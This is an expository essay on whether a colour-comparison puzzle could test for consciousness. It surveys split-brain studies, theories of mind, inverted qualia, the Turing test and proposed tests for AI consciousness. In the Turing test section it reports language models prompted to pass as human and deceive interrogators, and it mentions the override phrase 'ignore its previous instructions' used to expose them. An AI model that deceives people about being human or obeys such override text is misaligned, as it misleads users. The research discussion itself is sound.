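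There has been little formal research on the twins. Hirstein wrote that controlled studies were under way. About fifteen years later, the neuroscientist Christof Koch said in a debate that scientists had not studied the twins because their parents kept researchers away, according to Mind Matters' *Neuroscientist Christof Koch proposes a bold brain experiment*. The twins' shared vision has some clinical support, but the claim that they share thoughts rests mostly on what they and their relatives have said.

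Even shared vision might not mean a shared experience. According to the Oxford University Press post, scientists who had examined the twins believed that signals from one girl's eyes split and travelled to the visual areas of both brains. Hirstein pointed out that this would produce two similar experiences, one in each brain, just as two televisions can show the same broadcast. To share one experience, the twins would need a connection at a later stage, after the brain had formed the image.

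The twins are also still two people, who have different tastes, disagree often and sometimes fight. A physical connection between brains, even one that carries sensations, is therefore not enough to produce the merged subject that Gómez Emilsson needs.

Koch and his opponent in the debate, the neurosurgeon Michael Egnor, disagree about why the twins share sensations and emotions but not their intellects. Egnor thinks it is because the intellect is immaterial, and Mind Matters shares his view of the soul. Koch replied that the twins' bridge is in the wrong place for a full merger. Each girl has her own pair of cerebral hemispheres, and he thinks they would have a single intellect if their prefrontal areas were joined. Koch's explanation fits the same facts without an immaterial intellect, but nobody has observed such a connection.

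Koch thinks the number of fibres matters too. He imagines connecting his brain to Egnor's and adding more and more fibres, up to about 200 million, the number usually given for the corpus callosum. At first he would see through Egnor's eyes and still be himself. Beyond some threshold, he predicts, both minds would suddenly disappear and a new mind with four hemispheres would replace them. Sotala and Valpola estimate that a merger would take at least millions of connections. In 2012 they estimated that existing technology could make hundreds.

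The Hogan twins cannot help with the exocortex objection, because nobody doubts that each is conscious and nobody can disconnect them to see what each does alone. Surgeons have separated other conjoined twins. CBS News' *Twins conjoined at the head are separated in 25-hour surgery* describes an operation in St. Louis in February 2026 on two girls from Ethiopia, now aged two, whose brains were mostly separate, with a few small fused areas. The report does not mention any shared experiences, and the girls would have been far too young to solve a puzzle about such experiences.

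### One mind or two after the corpus callosum is cut

Gómez Emilsson models his bridge on the corpus callosum, which surgeons have cut since the middle of the twentieth century to control severe epilepsy. The Psychologist describes the classic experiments on these patients. Researchers showed an object on the patient's left, so that only the right hemisphere received the image. The patient could not name the object, because the left hemisphere usually controls speech, and could not point to it with the right hand. But the patient could pick out a matching picture with the left hand, which the right hemisphere controls.

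Some patients also found their hands working against each other. Mind Matters' *How Can We Know If Patients With Split Brains Have a Single Mind?* (2025) gives the example of a man who buttons his shirt with one hand while the other unbuttons it. This condition, called alien hand syndrome, is rare and usually passes within several months to a year.

Koch, in The MIT Press Reader's *What Split-Brain Patients Reveal About Consciousness*, infers that there are two conscious minds in one skull. The philosopher Elizabeth Schechter, in *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains*, also argues that some people have more than one conscious mind. Egnor, who has performed split-brain surgery, sees no evidence that one person can become two.

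Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged the classic picture in 2017. They tested two patients who could report, in speech or with either hand, that an object had appeared and where it was, whether it was on the left or the right. But they could not compare an object on the left with one on the right. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation had divided perception but not consciousness.

In such cases, the information might have travelled by a route other than the corpus callosum. The hemispheres are still connected below the cortex, though a speaker in the debate between Koch and Egnor estimated that there are only about 1,500 fibres there, against 200 million in the corpus callosum (Mind Matters, 2025). One hemisphere might also cue the other by moving the eyes or a hand, but the same speaker did not think patients appeared to do this.

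Speaks (2006), in *Persons, brain bisection, and the unity of consciousness*, explains that the experiments led Thomas Nagel to a more radical doubt about whether it makes sense to count minds at all. Others have suggested that the number of minds is between one and two. If they are right, a bridge might produce something that was neither one subject nor two, and the instruction to wait until the tester and the candidate had become a single subject would have no clear meaning.

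The dispute affects the merger more than the separation. If cutting the corpus callosum leaves one consciousness, as Pinto and colleagues believe, something else must be able to keep a mind unified, and a bridge modelled on the corpus callosum might not unite two people. The bridge might still let them compare colours, since the patients studied by Pinto and colleagues could no longer make similar comparisons across the two sides. But disconnecting two people would separate them more completely than the operation separates the hemispheres, because they have separate skulls and no fibres would remain between them.

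### Testing one hemisphere at a time

Frerichs proposes using the corpus callosum, which already connects the brain's two hemispheres, as the bridge. In the Wada test, which doctors use before some brain operations, an anaesthetic disables one hemisphere for a few minutes while the other stays awake. Frerichs treats the two awake hemispheres of a person with an intact corpus callosum as the merged subject, and the anaesthetic as a reversible way of separating them.

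The left hemisphere plays the tester and the right hemisphere plays the candidate. The experimenters first obtain consent from each hemisphere while the other is anaesthetised. The right hemisphere consents by ticking a box with the left hand, and the left hemisphere answers aloud. With both awake, they calibrate the colours. They then anaesthetise the right hemisphere and give the left the puzzle, but not enough time to solve it. When the right hemisphere wakes, the two go over the puzzle together.

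Next the experimenters anaesthetise the left hemisphere, and the right one works alone. After it signals that it has finished, they let both hemispheres be awake long enough to share the answer. Finally they anaesthetise the right hemisphere, and the left has to state the number. Frerichs concludes from a correct answer that the right hemisphere is conscious on its own.

The whole procedure puts a hemisphere to sleep five times. Each period is short, whereas counting just noticeable differences takes many careful judgements. Frerichs mentions several further obstacles:

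- The anaesthetic can cause confusion, a loss of verbal comprehension, and neglect of one side of space. He thinks that the experiment may need a more selective version of the Wada test.
- The side with language makes the better tester. This is usually the left, but not in everyone, so the experimenters would have to check each person first.
- A right hemisphere with little speech would have to reply in writing or perhaps by singing, which the anaesthetic can leave intact.
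- Nobody has built the qualia calibrator.

There is already good reason to think a single hemisphere can be conscious. iCog's *split brains and the compositional metaphysics of consciousness* points out that patients remain lucid after surgeons remove or disable one hemisphere, though they have difficulty with particular activities. If the right hemisphere passed the test, that would therefore confirm what most doctors already believe, and if it failed, it would be easy to blame the anaesthetic.

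It is harder to say whether there are two minds when both hemispheres are awake. Frerichs hopes his procedure could show this, but only one hemisphere is working in the decisive step. Blackmon, in *Hemispherectomies and Independently Conscious Brain Regions* (2016), adds the premise that whether something has a mind depends only on its internal physical properties. A hemisphere that is conscious while its neighbour is asleep should then still be a conscious mind when the neighbour wakes, provided its relevant properties stay the same. Blackmon concludes that a typical human brain contains many minds at once. Someone who thinks connections to the neighbour help determine where one mind ends and another begins will reject the premise, and a correct answer to the colour puzzle would give them no reason to change their view.

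The hemispheres have also spent a lifetime looking at the same colours and sharing what they learned, so this version is especially open to the objection that the candidate is using the tester's memories. Its practical advantage is that doctors already perform the Wada test, which experimenters could use to find out whether a hemisphere that was asleep can later recall what the other learned in the meantime. The two-person protocol depends on the same kind of transfer, because the candidate's answer has to reach the tester's memory.

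## What a correct answer shows under different theories of mind

Suppose the candidate, working alone, correctly reports that the agreed cyan is 23 just noticeable differences from the agreed orange, then gives four more correct counts of this kind. Suppose also that the experimenters have ruled out luck, outside help, the sedated tester and memories copied during the first merger. The candidate must then have produced these answers itself.

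The zombie objection is that a candidate without experience could have produced the same five numbers. Whether this is possible depends on what experience is and what it does, and philosophers disagree about both. Passing the test can therefore be close to proof of experience on one theory and almost no evidence of it on another.

### If experience does work that nothing else can do

This is Gómez Emilsson's own view. In Qualia Computing's *A workable solution to the problem of other minds*, he infers that a candidate that passes the test "utilizes conscious algorithms". The best argument for this inference is his account of phenomenal binding. He argues that the parts of an ordinary computer affect one another only through signals, which take time to travel, so the computer has no single state as a whole at any moment. He thinks the parts of an experience belong to a whole at once, and that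 the whole changes the parts. For example, a square looks different when someone sees it as the side of a cube.

If comparing two colours requires a whole of this kind, and only experience provides one, then no zombie could count the steps, and five correct numbers would practically prove that the entity is conscious.

The comparison probably does not require such a whole. A device could measure one patch, store the result, measure the other and subtract. The delay between signals would not matter, because the task does not require an instantaneous answer. Gómez Emilsson would have to show that a judgement of felt difference cannot be split into steps like these.

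Qualia Computing suggests an experiment in which surgeons replace the corpus callosum with synthetic neurons that do the same large-scale job, and researchers see whether the unity of consciousness breaks down. If the patient could no longer compare a colour on the left with one on the right, that would suggest that the comparison depends on more than the signals the fibres carry, although the synthetic neurons might have failed to reproduce some of those signals. If the patient compared colours as well as before, the researchers could not tell from the answers whether unity had survived or the comparison had never needed it.

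### If experience has no effects

Rapaport (2022) recalls in *A Role for Qualia* that the philosopher Frank Jackson defended epiphenomenalism about qualia in 1982 and later changed his mind. If the view is right, the candidate's internal machinery produced the number 23, and any accompanying feeling played no part in producing it. A zombie with the same machinery would pass too, memory thread included.

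An epiphenomenalist could still learn something from a pass. Exhaust fumes do not drive a car, but anyone who sees a petrol car moving can expect fumes. Similarly, if laws of nature link certain brain processes to experiences, a pass might show that the candidate has one of those processes. But electric cars move without producing fumes, and a different kind of process might produce the same answer without experience. The tester would need to know which kind produced the answer, and cannot tell from the answer alone.

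Rapaport suspects that qualia affect behaviour. A driver who sees a red light can decide whether to stop. If infrared light influenced the driver without causing any sensation, the driver would react without choosing to. He concludes that people may be partial zombies, but that a complete zombie could not choose how to respond to what it senses. Counting colour steps is a deliberate task, so on his view a complete zombie could not do it.

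But the driver in the infrared case lacks both a sensation of the infrared light and any information about it to use in making a decision. A robot could have such information if its light sensor sent readings to the part that plans its actions, and it would still be unclear whether the robot felt anything. The example therefore shows that deliberate choice requires usable information, which is less than Rapaport needs.

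### If experience is a matter of organisation

Functionalists think something is a mental state because of the job it does, whatever it consists of. *AI and Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel, 2026) gives the example of pain, which for a functionalist is a state that typically results from damage to the body and leads to avoidance, protection of the injured part and calls to the doctor. An octopus or an alien could be in pain if something inside it did that job.

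On this view, the zombie objection is much weaker. A candidate that notices small differences between colours, remembers them, compares them and reports the result has states that perform many of the functions of colour experience. If its states performed all of those functions, it would have colour experience.

A correct answer is especially good evidence under global workspace theory, which Schwitzgebel describes as probably the leading scientific theory of consciousness. According to this theory, information is conscious when it is widely available to processes such as memory, planning and speech. A candidate could hardly solve the puzzle in the intended way if its colour information reached only one of these processes.

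The candidate might have solved the puzzle in another way. Rapaport describes a simple programming language for a robot that can turn left but has no basic instruction for turning right. A programmer can make it turn right with three left turns, or with seven. Someone who sees only which way the robot ends up facing cannot tell which program it ran. Similarly, a candidate might count colour steps by looking, or apply a formula to readings from a light sensor. Functionalists care about that difference, so they would want to inspect the candidate as well as check its answer.

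How much a humanlike answer shows also depends on why the candidate gives it. Schwitzgebel compares some AI systems to viceroy butterflies, which deter predators because their wing patterns resemble those of the poisonous monarch. Someone who knows about the mimicry can't infer from the pattern alone that a butterfly is poisonous, although it may be. Similarly, if engineers trained a candidate on people's colour judgements so that its answers would convince testers, the training would explain why it passed. Passing would then give little reason to believe that the candidate was conscious, but it wouldn't rule out consciousness.

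### If the material or the causal structure matters

Other theorists think consciousness depends on what a system is made of, or on how its parts physically affect one another. On the simplest version, a creature needs neurons, or something very like them, to feel anything. The philosopher Evan Thompson and the neuroscientist Anil Seth connect consciousness with life. As Schwitzgebel explains, they argue that a conscious system must continually regenerate its own parts and maintain a boundary between itself and its surroundings.

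Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* that integrated information theory identifies the quality of an experience with a structure of causes and effects within the system. Researchers would work out this structure from the system's physical units and their state, information that a list of five correct numbers does not contain.

Under all these theories, a correct answer alone does not establish whether the entity is conscious. A human who passes is already made of the right material, so passing adds little evidence. If a silicon machine gives the same answer, the tester still has to find out whether silicon can support experience.

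In a well-known thought experiment meant to show that silicon can support consciousness, surgeons replace a person's neurons one by one with silicon chips that do the same work. The person behaves as before, and would presumably still count 23 steps from cyan to orange. Supporters conclude that the person is still conscious. Schwitzgebel objects that the person's reports cannot settle this, for the same reason as in McGinn's example of a silicon visual cortex.

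Schwitzgebel also cites the philosopher Rosa Cao, who doubts that such chips are possible. A neuron's behavior depends on tiny differences in timing, the chemicals in the blood and many other biological details, and perhaps only another neuron could respond to all of them in the same way. If she is right, a silicon candidate might give slightly different counts from a human because its parts have different timing, and failing for that reason would not show that it lacked experience.

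Schwitzgebel thinks consciousness probably does not require biology very similar to ours. He argues that the universe is so large that other sophisticated beings have probably evolved, and that it would be a suspicious coincidence if only those on Earth were conscious. This is a reason not to dismiss a passing result from an unfamiliar creature, but it does not show which materials can support consciousness.

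### If qualia as usually conceived do not exist

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia*, the illusionist philosopher Daniel Dennett argued against the idea of properties that are private, intrinsic, impossible to put into words and directly known to the person who has them. Rapaport explains Dennett's position by comparing qualia to the way the sun seems to go round the earth. In both cases, what needs explaining is why it seems that way.

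If this is right, the puzzle could at most test the candidate's self-model, its simplified picture of what is happening inside it. A pass might show that the candidate's picture of its colour vision closely matches the tester's picture of their own. That could be an important result, because the tester has no qualia of the disputed kind either, so the two might be alike in every way that matters.

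But counting steps may be too simple to test a self-model. The candidate has to tell patches apart and keep a tally, which it could do without representing itself as having private feelings. An illusionist would learn more by asking why it believes its colours are hard to describe, if it does.

### The dilemma about relations and qualities

Another objection applies whichever of these theories is correct. The tester must be able to state the answer and check it. "The cyan is 23 steps from the orange" meets this requirement, but it describes a relation between two experiences, and a table of numbers can represent that relation without any experience. If there is more to how the cyan looks than its relations to other colours, the answer cannot include it.

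The puzzle therefore has a problem as a test of consciousness, because a candidate without experience could in principle have the answer if it is about relations, and no candidate can state the answer if it is about something else.

Rapaport supports the second half with an example. If someone hidden behind a fire engine says their shirt is the same red as the engine, the listener learns how the two colours are related but not how either looks to the speaker. He makes a similar point about numbers. Mathematicians can use different sets as the number 3, and arithmetic works equally well with each, so it fixes the role of 3 but not what fills that role. *The Quantification Horizon Theory of Consciousness* (2017) also holds that the relations between qualia are measurable, while the character of each one is not.

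Gómez Emilsson could reply to the first half that having an answer is different from finding it. A table can contain the number 23, but somebody had to discover that number, and measuring the light alone would not have revealed it. *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* (2024) points out that wavelengths form a line, whereas the hues people see form a ring. Researchers discovered the shape of colour space by asking people which of two colours looked more like a third.

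This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a simple light meter could solve the puzzle. It shows that the answer depends on the perceiver, but not that the perceiver must be conscious. The number of steps someone can distinguish depends on their eyes and brain, and a device with similar sensitivities might produce similar counts. We would need experiments to find out whether any actual device does.

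He could also reply that the candidate does not have to put the quality into words, because the merged subject can experience it directly. But that brings back the exocortex objection.

The most ambitious reply is that a complete account of the relations leaves nothing out. Researchers in the Qualia Structure programme, who map experiences using people's judgements of similarity, appeal to a mathematical result, the Yoneda lemma. The idea, as Hendren and colleagues explain it, is that all of an object's relations to other objects together fully characterise it. If this holds for colours, a complete map would capture how cyan looks.

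The five counts are a very small part of that totality. More importantly, a printed map of colour space has the right relations too, and nobody thinks the map sees colours. Someone who holds that the relations fix the quality therefore has to add that the relations exist in a particular form. Hendren and colleagues do this by holding that all quality is structure, where "structure" means a system's internal causal structure. They treat a match between two people's similarity judgements as necessary for having the same experience, but not as direct evidence of it.

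### Inverted colours

The inverted spectrum is the standard test of whether relations determine qualities. John Locke imagined that a violet might give one person the experience that a marigold gives another. Both would call the violet blue and the marigold yellow, and neither would notice the difference. If this is possible, two people could give the same answers to every question about colour and still have different experiences.

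A simple model shows when such a swap would go unnoticed. Imagine twelve hues evenly spaced around a ring, and suppose the only facts about them are the distances between them. There are 24 ways to match one person's ring to another's while preserving every distance, because the ring has twelve rotations, counting the one that leaves it unchanged, and twelve reflections. *The Quantification Horizon Theory of Consciousness* explains that establishing the match for one hue leaves two possibilities, and also establishing the match for its neighbour leaves only one.

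The phenomenal bridge could supply matches like these. If the merged subject compared the tester's yellow and a neighbouring orange with the candidate's, the distances between colours would determine the remaining matches. But this works only if the candidate has colour experiences.

Human colour space is also less regular than the model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people can distinguish more hues between blue and red than between yellow and green. The most vivid yellows are lighter than the most vivid reds and blues. Dark blue still looks blue, but dark yellow looks brown.

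These irregularities would reveal Locke's swap. Suppose the candidate's hues were rotated halfway round the ring, so that it had yellowish-green experiences where the tester had bluish-red ones. There are fewer distinguishable yellowish greens than bluish reds, so the candidate would count fewer steps between blue and red than the tester did. The colour puzzle is well suited to detecting this difference.

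*Explaining Colour Phenomenology* concludes that there are enough irregularities to rule out any systematic inversion. Others are less sure. The psychologist Stephen Palmer found three more promising inversions, such as one that swaps red with green and leaves blue, yellow, black and white unchanged, though some of the irregularities still count against them. Littlejohn argues in *On the Coherence of Inversion* that an attempted proof that undetectable inversion is impossible proves too much, and that even someone drawn to functionalism may reasonably remain undecided.

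Another response is to imagine different perceivers. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker considered people who see only black, white and grey, whose shades might be easier to reverse. The philosophers David Hilbert and Mark Kalderon reply that every possible space of qualities must be irregular, so the perceivers the argument requires could not exist.

If they are right, each colour has a unique place in the pattern, so yellow, for instance, could be identified by its relations alone. This counts in favour of the view that relations fix qualities. A swap might still go unnoticed in practice, because a difference that is detectable in principle may be extremely subtle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inverted Qualia* point out.

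But the irregularities do not rule out a zombie, a candidate that has no qualities, because a computer can store an irregular map as easily as a regular one. They show which quality goes where only if we assume the candidate has qualities.

### Block's harder problem

The philosopher Ned Block comes close to describing a phenomenal puzzle in *The Harder Problem of Consciousness* (2002), where he imagines asking Commander Data, an android from *Star Trek*, whether red is closer to purple than blue is to yellow. People answer such questions by drawing on a complex space of colour experiences. Data has an internal space that works in the same way, but his brain is physically very different from ours. Block thinks anyone who knows the human colour space from the inside must take seriously the possibility that Data knows his own in a similar way.

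Block does not think that Data's answers settle whether Data is conscious. Experience could play an essential part in human colour judgements and no part in Data's. The argument that experience must have helped Data answer the question because it helps people assumes that the same effects must have the same causes. Block's counterexample is a pair of computers that perform the same calculations, one using electricity and the other using fluid in pipes. The fluid is essential to the second computer's calculations, but it doesn't follow that the first contains fluid.

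The harder problem is that two widely held beliefs are in tension when applied to Data. The first is that consciousness probably has a scientific nature, which suggests that conscious beings share some underlying physical property. Data lacks any such property that scientists could identify by studying humans, so the natural presumption is that he is not conscious. The second is that consciousness is real and a being's behavior does not settle whether it is conscious, which leaves open whether Data is conscious.

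Data would be conscious under some physical theories. Consciousness might be the property of having either a brain like ours or one like Data's, or it might be the general organisation that he shares with us. Block finds nothing incoherent in either theory, but he objects that nobody has any idea what evidence could give us good grounds to accept one of them. The science of consciousness has to start from humans and similar animals. To extend it to beings like Data, scientists would first need to know whether those beings were conscious.

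A pass by a human is easier to interpret because the tester and the candidate have the same kind of brain, so the same answer probably has the same sort of cause. The philosopher Brian McLaughlin thinks that behaviour matters mainly as evidence of this physical similarity. People are confident that a baby has experiences, but they would doubt that a robot with exactly the same behaviour has them. Block agrees that physical similarity is a large part of the reason for believing in other minds, but he denies that it is the whole reason. Consciousness itself might be the shared cause of similar behaviour, even in physically different beings.

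Block's version of Data matches humans only in ways that are common knowledge, and in whatever follows from those. It is common knowledge that pain makes people moan, but not that the just noticeable difference, the smallest noticeable change in a stimulus, grows as the stimulus becomes stronger (the Weber–Fechner law). Data might therefore answer the question about red and purple correctly and still get the step counts wrong.

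Such a failure would be hard to interpret. Block raises the same question about another regularity, the relation between the strength of a stimulus and how strong people judge it to be. It might be a law of consciousness or only of the human nervous system. To find out which, scientists would need to know whether beings that break it are conscious. If engineers adjusted Data so that his counts matched a human's, he would pass, and nobody would know whether they had given him experience or merely changed his sensitivity.

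Block mentions what Shoemaker calls the Frege–Schlick view, on which it makes sense to compare experiences within one person's life but not between people. If this view is right, the merged subject could compare two yellows while the bridge was connected, but after the separation there would be no fact about whether the tester's yellow looked like the candidate's.

The table sets out what each theory implies for a candidate that works alone, assuming that the experimenters have excluded luck and outside help.

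| Theory | What a pass means | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Experience does work that nothing else can do | The candidate is almost certainly conscious, provided that the puzzle requires that work | The candidate may be conscious but lack the skill, memory or patience |
| Epiphenomenalism | The candidate has machinery that can produce the answer, which may or may not produce experience | The machinery cannot produce the answer, but it may still produce experience |
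| Functionalism | The candidate is conscious if it reached the answer through the right organisation | The candidate lacks one ability, and may have the organisation that consciousness requires |
| Consciousness depends on material or causal structure | The question stays open until someone examines the candidate's physical make-up | The question stays open for the same reason |
| Illusionism | The candidate can discriminate colours and may have a self-model like the tester's | The candidate may have a different self-model, or be unable to report on it |
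| Relations fix qualities | If the candidate has colour experiences, they may resemble the tester's | The candidate may have colour experiences with a different structure |

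## Comparison with the Turing test and other tests that treat a pass as sufficient

The colour puzzle is one of several tests whose designers treat a pass as enough to show consciousness and a failure as inconclusive. Udell and Schwitzgebel call these sufficiency tests in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*. Most of the others are meant for machines and use conversation or pictures instead of a bridge between brains.

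### Turing's imitation game

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game for deciding whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine, and each tries to convince the interrogator that they are the human. The machine passes if the interrogator cannot reliably tell them apart. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. Schwitzgebel points out that this is a fairly low standard, because the interrogator is an ordinary person, the conversation is short and the machine may lose most of its games.

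Turing meant the imitation game to address whether machines can think, not whether they are conscious. He wrote that he did not want to suggest there was "no mystery about consciousness", but he thought he could answer his question without solving it. Later writers adapted the game to test for consciousness. Schwitzgebel thinks Turing was wise to leave consciousness out, because whether a robot feels anything is a matter of fact, while saying that it "thinks" the pills are in drawer A is partly a matter of convenience.

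Gómez Emilsson has two complaints about testing for consciousness by conversation. Conscious beings can fail, and a good imitation can pass.

The first complaint is clearly right. Dogs and infants cannot take part, and adults sometimes fail too. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports that interrogators in a public online version of the game judged real people to be human only 66% of the time. But even fewer conscious beings could solve the colour puzzle, so the case for it has to rest on the second complaint, that conversation is too easy to imitate.

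### How language models did in the game

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the game in Turing's original form, with a human and an AI system questioned at the same time. They recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each interrogator had five minutes to exchange messages with both on a split screen, and then chose which one was human. They analyzed 1,023 games.

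The researchers tested three language models and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. In some games they instructed the model to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. In others they gave it only some background information and an instruction to convince the interrogator that it was human.

| AI system | Share of games in which the interrogator chose it as the human |
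|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with the persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without the persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without the persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without the persona | 21% |

Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check that the interrogators were not just guessing. They conclude that both models with the persona passed, because interrogators could not reliably pick out the human. In two earlier experiments with the same three-party design but older language models, interrogators identified the machine more than 90% of the time.

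Whenever a machine wins this game, the interrogator has mistaken a person for a machine. This happened in 73% of games when GPT-4.5 used the persona, although nobody doubts that the human was conscious. The persona also doubled GPT-4.5's success rate, but instructions about slang are unlikely to have made the difference between a system with experiences and one without.

The interrogators asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences in half of the games, but asking about human experiences was among the least effective ways of identifying the human. They did best when they wrote something strange to see how the witness would react, or told it to ignore its previous instructions. They also tended to be right when they judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something that an AI system should know. These clues help to distinguish people from current language models, but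 they have little to do with whether either has experiences.

A stricter version of the Turing test might use trained judges and conversations of an hour or more, and fail the machine if 51% of the judges identified it. Schwitzgebel wrote in January 2026 that language models would not pass such a test for a long time, if ever. But he does not think strictness solves the problem. If a machine's inner workings differ from a human's, experts can probably find some situation in which it answers differently, and the same would be true of a conscious visitor from another planet. He sees no reason to expect an intermediate standard to pass all and only the conscious candidates.

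### Why imitation weakens the evidence

Mimicry, as Schwitzgebel defines it, involves a model, a mimic and a receiver. The model has a visible feature that normally indicates something else about it. The mimic has a similar feature because of how the receiver will respond to the resemblance. For example, when a person says "hello", the word normally indicates an intention to greet someone. A doll says "hello" because its makers knew how buyers would react, so nobody should infer that it intends to greet them.

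Something is a mimic when its effect on an audience explains its behaviour, so learning from other people is not enough to make it one. Someone who copies a swimmer's strokes well enough is really swimming. A child who learns the word for a new object also copies adults, but the best explanation of what the child says is usually that the child has recognised the object.

Schwitzgebel thinks imitation best explains why early language models sounded human, since developers trained them to produce text resembling human text. Later training complicates this argument, because developers also reward models for correct or useful answers, but he thinks imitation is still the best explanation for current models. AlphaGo, by contrast, learned the board game Go by playing against itself and was not built to resemble a human player. Few people think AlphaGo is conscious, so the absence of mimicry is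 not itself evidence of consciousness.

Knowing that a system is a mimic removes the usual reason to infer that it is conscious, but does not settle whether it is, just as knowing that the viceroy butterfly mimics the monarch does not settle whether it is toxic.

Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, conclude that the same behaviour can justify different judgements about whether an entity is conscious. If an alien leaves a spaceship and greets us, we should assume by default that it is conscious, but we should not assume this about a robot built to imitate people that leaves a factory and greets us. We know that the robot's makers wanted it to seem friendly, which could explain its greeting, and we have no comparable information about the alien.

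Gómez Emilsson's protocol does not examine the candidate's history. This matters little for an animal or an unresponsive patient, since nobody built either to pass a test. With a machine, the tester would need to know how it was trained before deciding how strong the evidence from a correct answer is.

### Argonov's machine that has never heard of consciousness

One response to imitation is to make sure the candidate has nothing to imitate. Argonov (2014), in *Experimental Methods for Unraveling the Mind–Body Problem*, uses the term "phenomenal judgements" for statements about consciousness. He thinks the philosophical puzzles of consciousness are so intricate that nothing could describe them in detail by accident, just as a random program would not reproduce the books of Descartes. Anything that describes them must have a source of information, and Argonov lists five:

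1. The speaker is describing the physical states in its own brain or hardware that correspond to consciousness.
2. The speaker is making a cognitive error and describing a problem that does not really exist.
3. Something immaterial, such as a soul, is influencing the speaker's body.
4. The speaker has innate knowledge that derives from someone's consciousness, though not necessarily its own.
5. The speaker has learned from outside sources, such as books and conversations.

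Argonov imagines an intelligent computer whose builders give it no philosophical knowledge and keep it away from philosophical discussions while it learns. This rules out both innate philosophical knowledge and outside sources of it. The computer is deterministic, so its program and inputs fix everything it does. The experimenters can inspect its memory to confirm that it followed its program, which rules out an immaterial influence.

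Suppose the computer nevertheless raises all the main puzzles about consciousness, including how qualia can seem impossible to describe and why experience is unified. Then it must be either describing its own states or making a cognitive error.

Argonov excludes error by assuming that "consciousness" is not a senseless term. If errors could produce all these puzzles, he reasons, there would be no reason to think the puzzles concerned anything real, even in humans. The remaining explanation is that the computer is describing its own conscious states.

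The last step does not follow, because people might be describing real experiences while the computer was making a systematic mistake about itself. For example, it might have a simplified model of its own colour processing, find no parts in that model, and report that colours have a simple quality it cannot describe. Discovering such a machine would give people some reason to wonder whether they were making the same mistake, but it would not prove that they were. Either consciousness or error could therefore explain a pass.

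Argonov presents his starting assumptions as common sense and does not claim to have proved them. He suggests that an operator could begin the test by asking a computer whether an identical one might see red the way the first sees blue. He expects a computer without consciousness to answer that red is simply red, or that it does not understand the question. A conscious one might say that it had already wondered about this.

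He has good reason to require the computer to raise all the puzzles. In an earlier thought experiment, he described a self-learning robot that seemed able to arrive at ideas about the self and reincarnation, but not at the problem of qualia. If he is right about that robot, a machine could start talking about life after death without giving much evidence of felt experience.

Argonov says that failing the test "proves nothing". The computer might be conscious but not intelligent enough to notice the puzzles, or it might lack the vocabulary to express them, as a person who had never read or heard any philosophy might. And if consciousness depends on chemistry or quantum processes that an ordinary computer does not have, the computer would fail even though consciousness is physical.

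Argonov would also exclude a computer that contains a detailed model of another creature, since the model could give the computer knowledge of consciousness. He has a separate test for that case. If a simulated creature produces phenomenal judgements without being taught them, he concludes that a creature of that kind is conscious, but draws no conclusion about the computer running the simulation.

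### The AI Consciousness Test

Udell and Schwitzgebel describe a similar test proposed by the philosopher Susan Schneider and her collaborator Edwin Turner. The candidate is a highly intelligent AI system that can communicate only through a chat terminal. Its developers cut it off from the internet and prevent it from learning much about consciousness or neuroscience. The testers ask it about ideas that people understand easily because they have experiences, such as surviving death, leaving one's body or swapping bodies with someone.

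Even children can follow *Freaky Friday*, a film in which a mother and daughter swap bodies. Schneider thinks they can because they know from their own case that there is something it is like to be someone. A machine without experience should not be able to make sense of swapping bodies, though it could still discuss a film about two people who swap jobs. Schneider's argument is that if a machine talks about swapping bodies as naturally as people do, the best explanation is that it is conscious.

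It is hard to decide how much the machine should be allowed to know. One sample question is whether it could survive the permanent deletion of its program. The machine must know what survival is to understand this question, and it needs words such as "sad" and "afraid" to respond as a conscious being might. A clever machine could combine that information into a suitable answer. It might associate deletion with death and death with sadness, and reply that it would be sad to be deleted. If the developers taught it less, it might fail because it did not understand the question. Udell and Schwitzgebel allow for the sake of argument that there is a suitable level of knowledge between these extremes, but nobody has shown how to find it.

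Li and Zhang (2025), in *The Principles of Human-like Conscious Machine*, object that a sufficiently sophisticated system might answer such questions by statistical inference. They propose asking about the general features of experience instead, and compare this to testing whether someone has seen a rare coin by describing one side and asking them to describe the other. They conclude that a machine is conscious if, without any outside information about consciousness, it can describe as many of the main features of consciousness as a person can, including its unity and the difficulty of putting it into words.

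Li and Zhang consider whether the machine might have formed some other concept that happens to have the same features. They reply that we have no better evidence for other people's consciousness, so we should be equally confident about the machine. But we have other evidence about people, because their brains and bodies are like our own. People also learn to talk about feelings from those around them, so they don't meet Li and Zhang's condition.

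### Rivelli's test with probabilities

Rivelli (2025), in *Probing for Qualia in AI systems*, presents a version of the test in which a pass makes consciousness more probable without proving it. He would train language models on text that contains no discussion of consciousness and see whether they raise the subject themselves. He assumes that qualia are necessary for intelligent thought in general, including a machine's. If that assumption is wrong, his test cannot detect qualia.

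In the simpler procedure, a trained interviewer approaches the subject indirectly, for example by asking whether someone who had a terrifying dream and forgot it on waking had really felt terror. In a second procedure, several models that don't know the philosophy talk among themselves about topics such as dreams, pain and colours. Another model that doesn't know the philosophy keeps the conversation going, while a model that does know it watches for the puzzles but takes no part.

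Rivelli measures the strength of the evidence with the Bayes factor, also called the likelihood ratio. For a pass, it is how many times more probable that result is if the candidate is conscious than if it is not. In symbols, with H for "the candidate has qualia that affect its behaviour" and E for "it spontaneously raises a puzzle about qualia", the ratio is

P(E | H) / P(E | not H).

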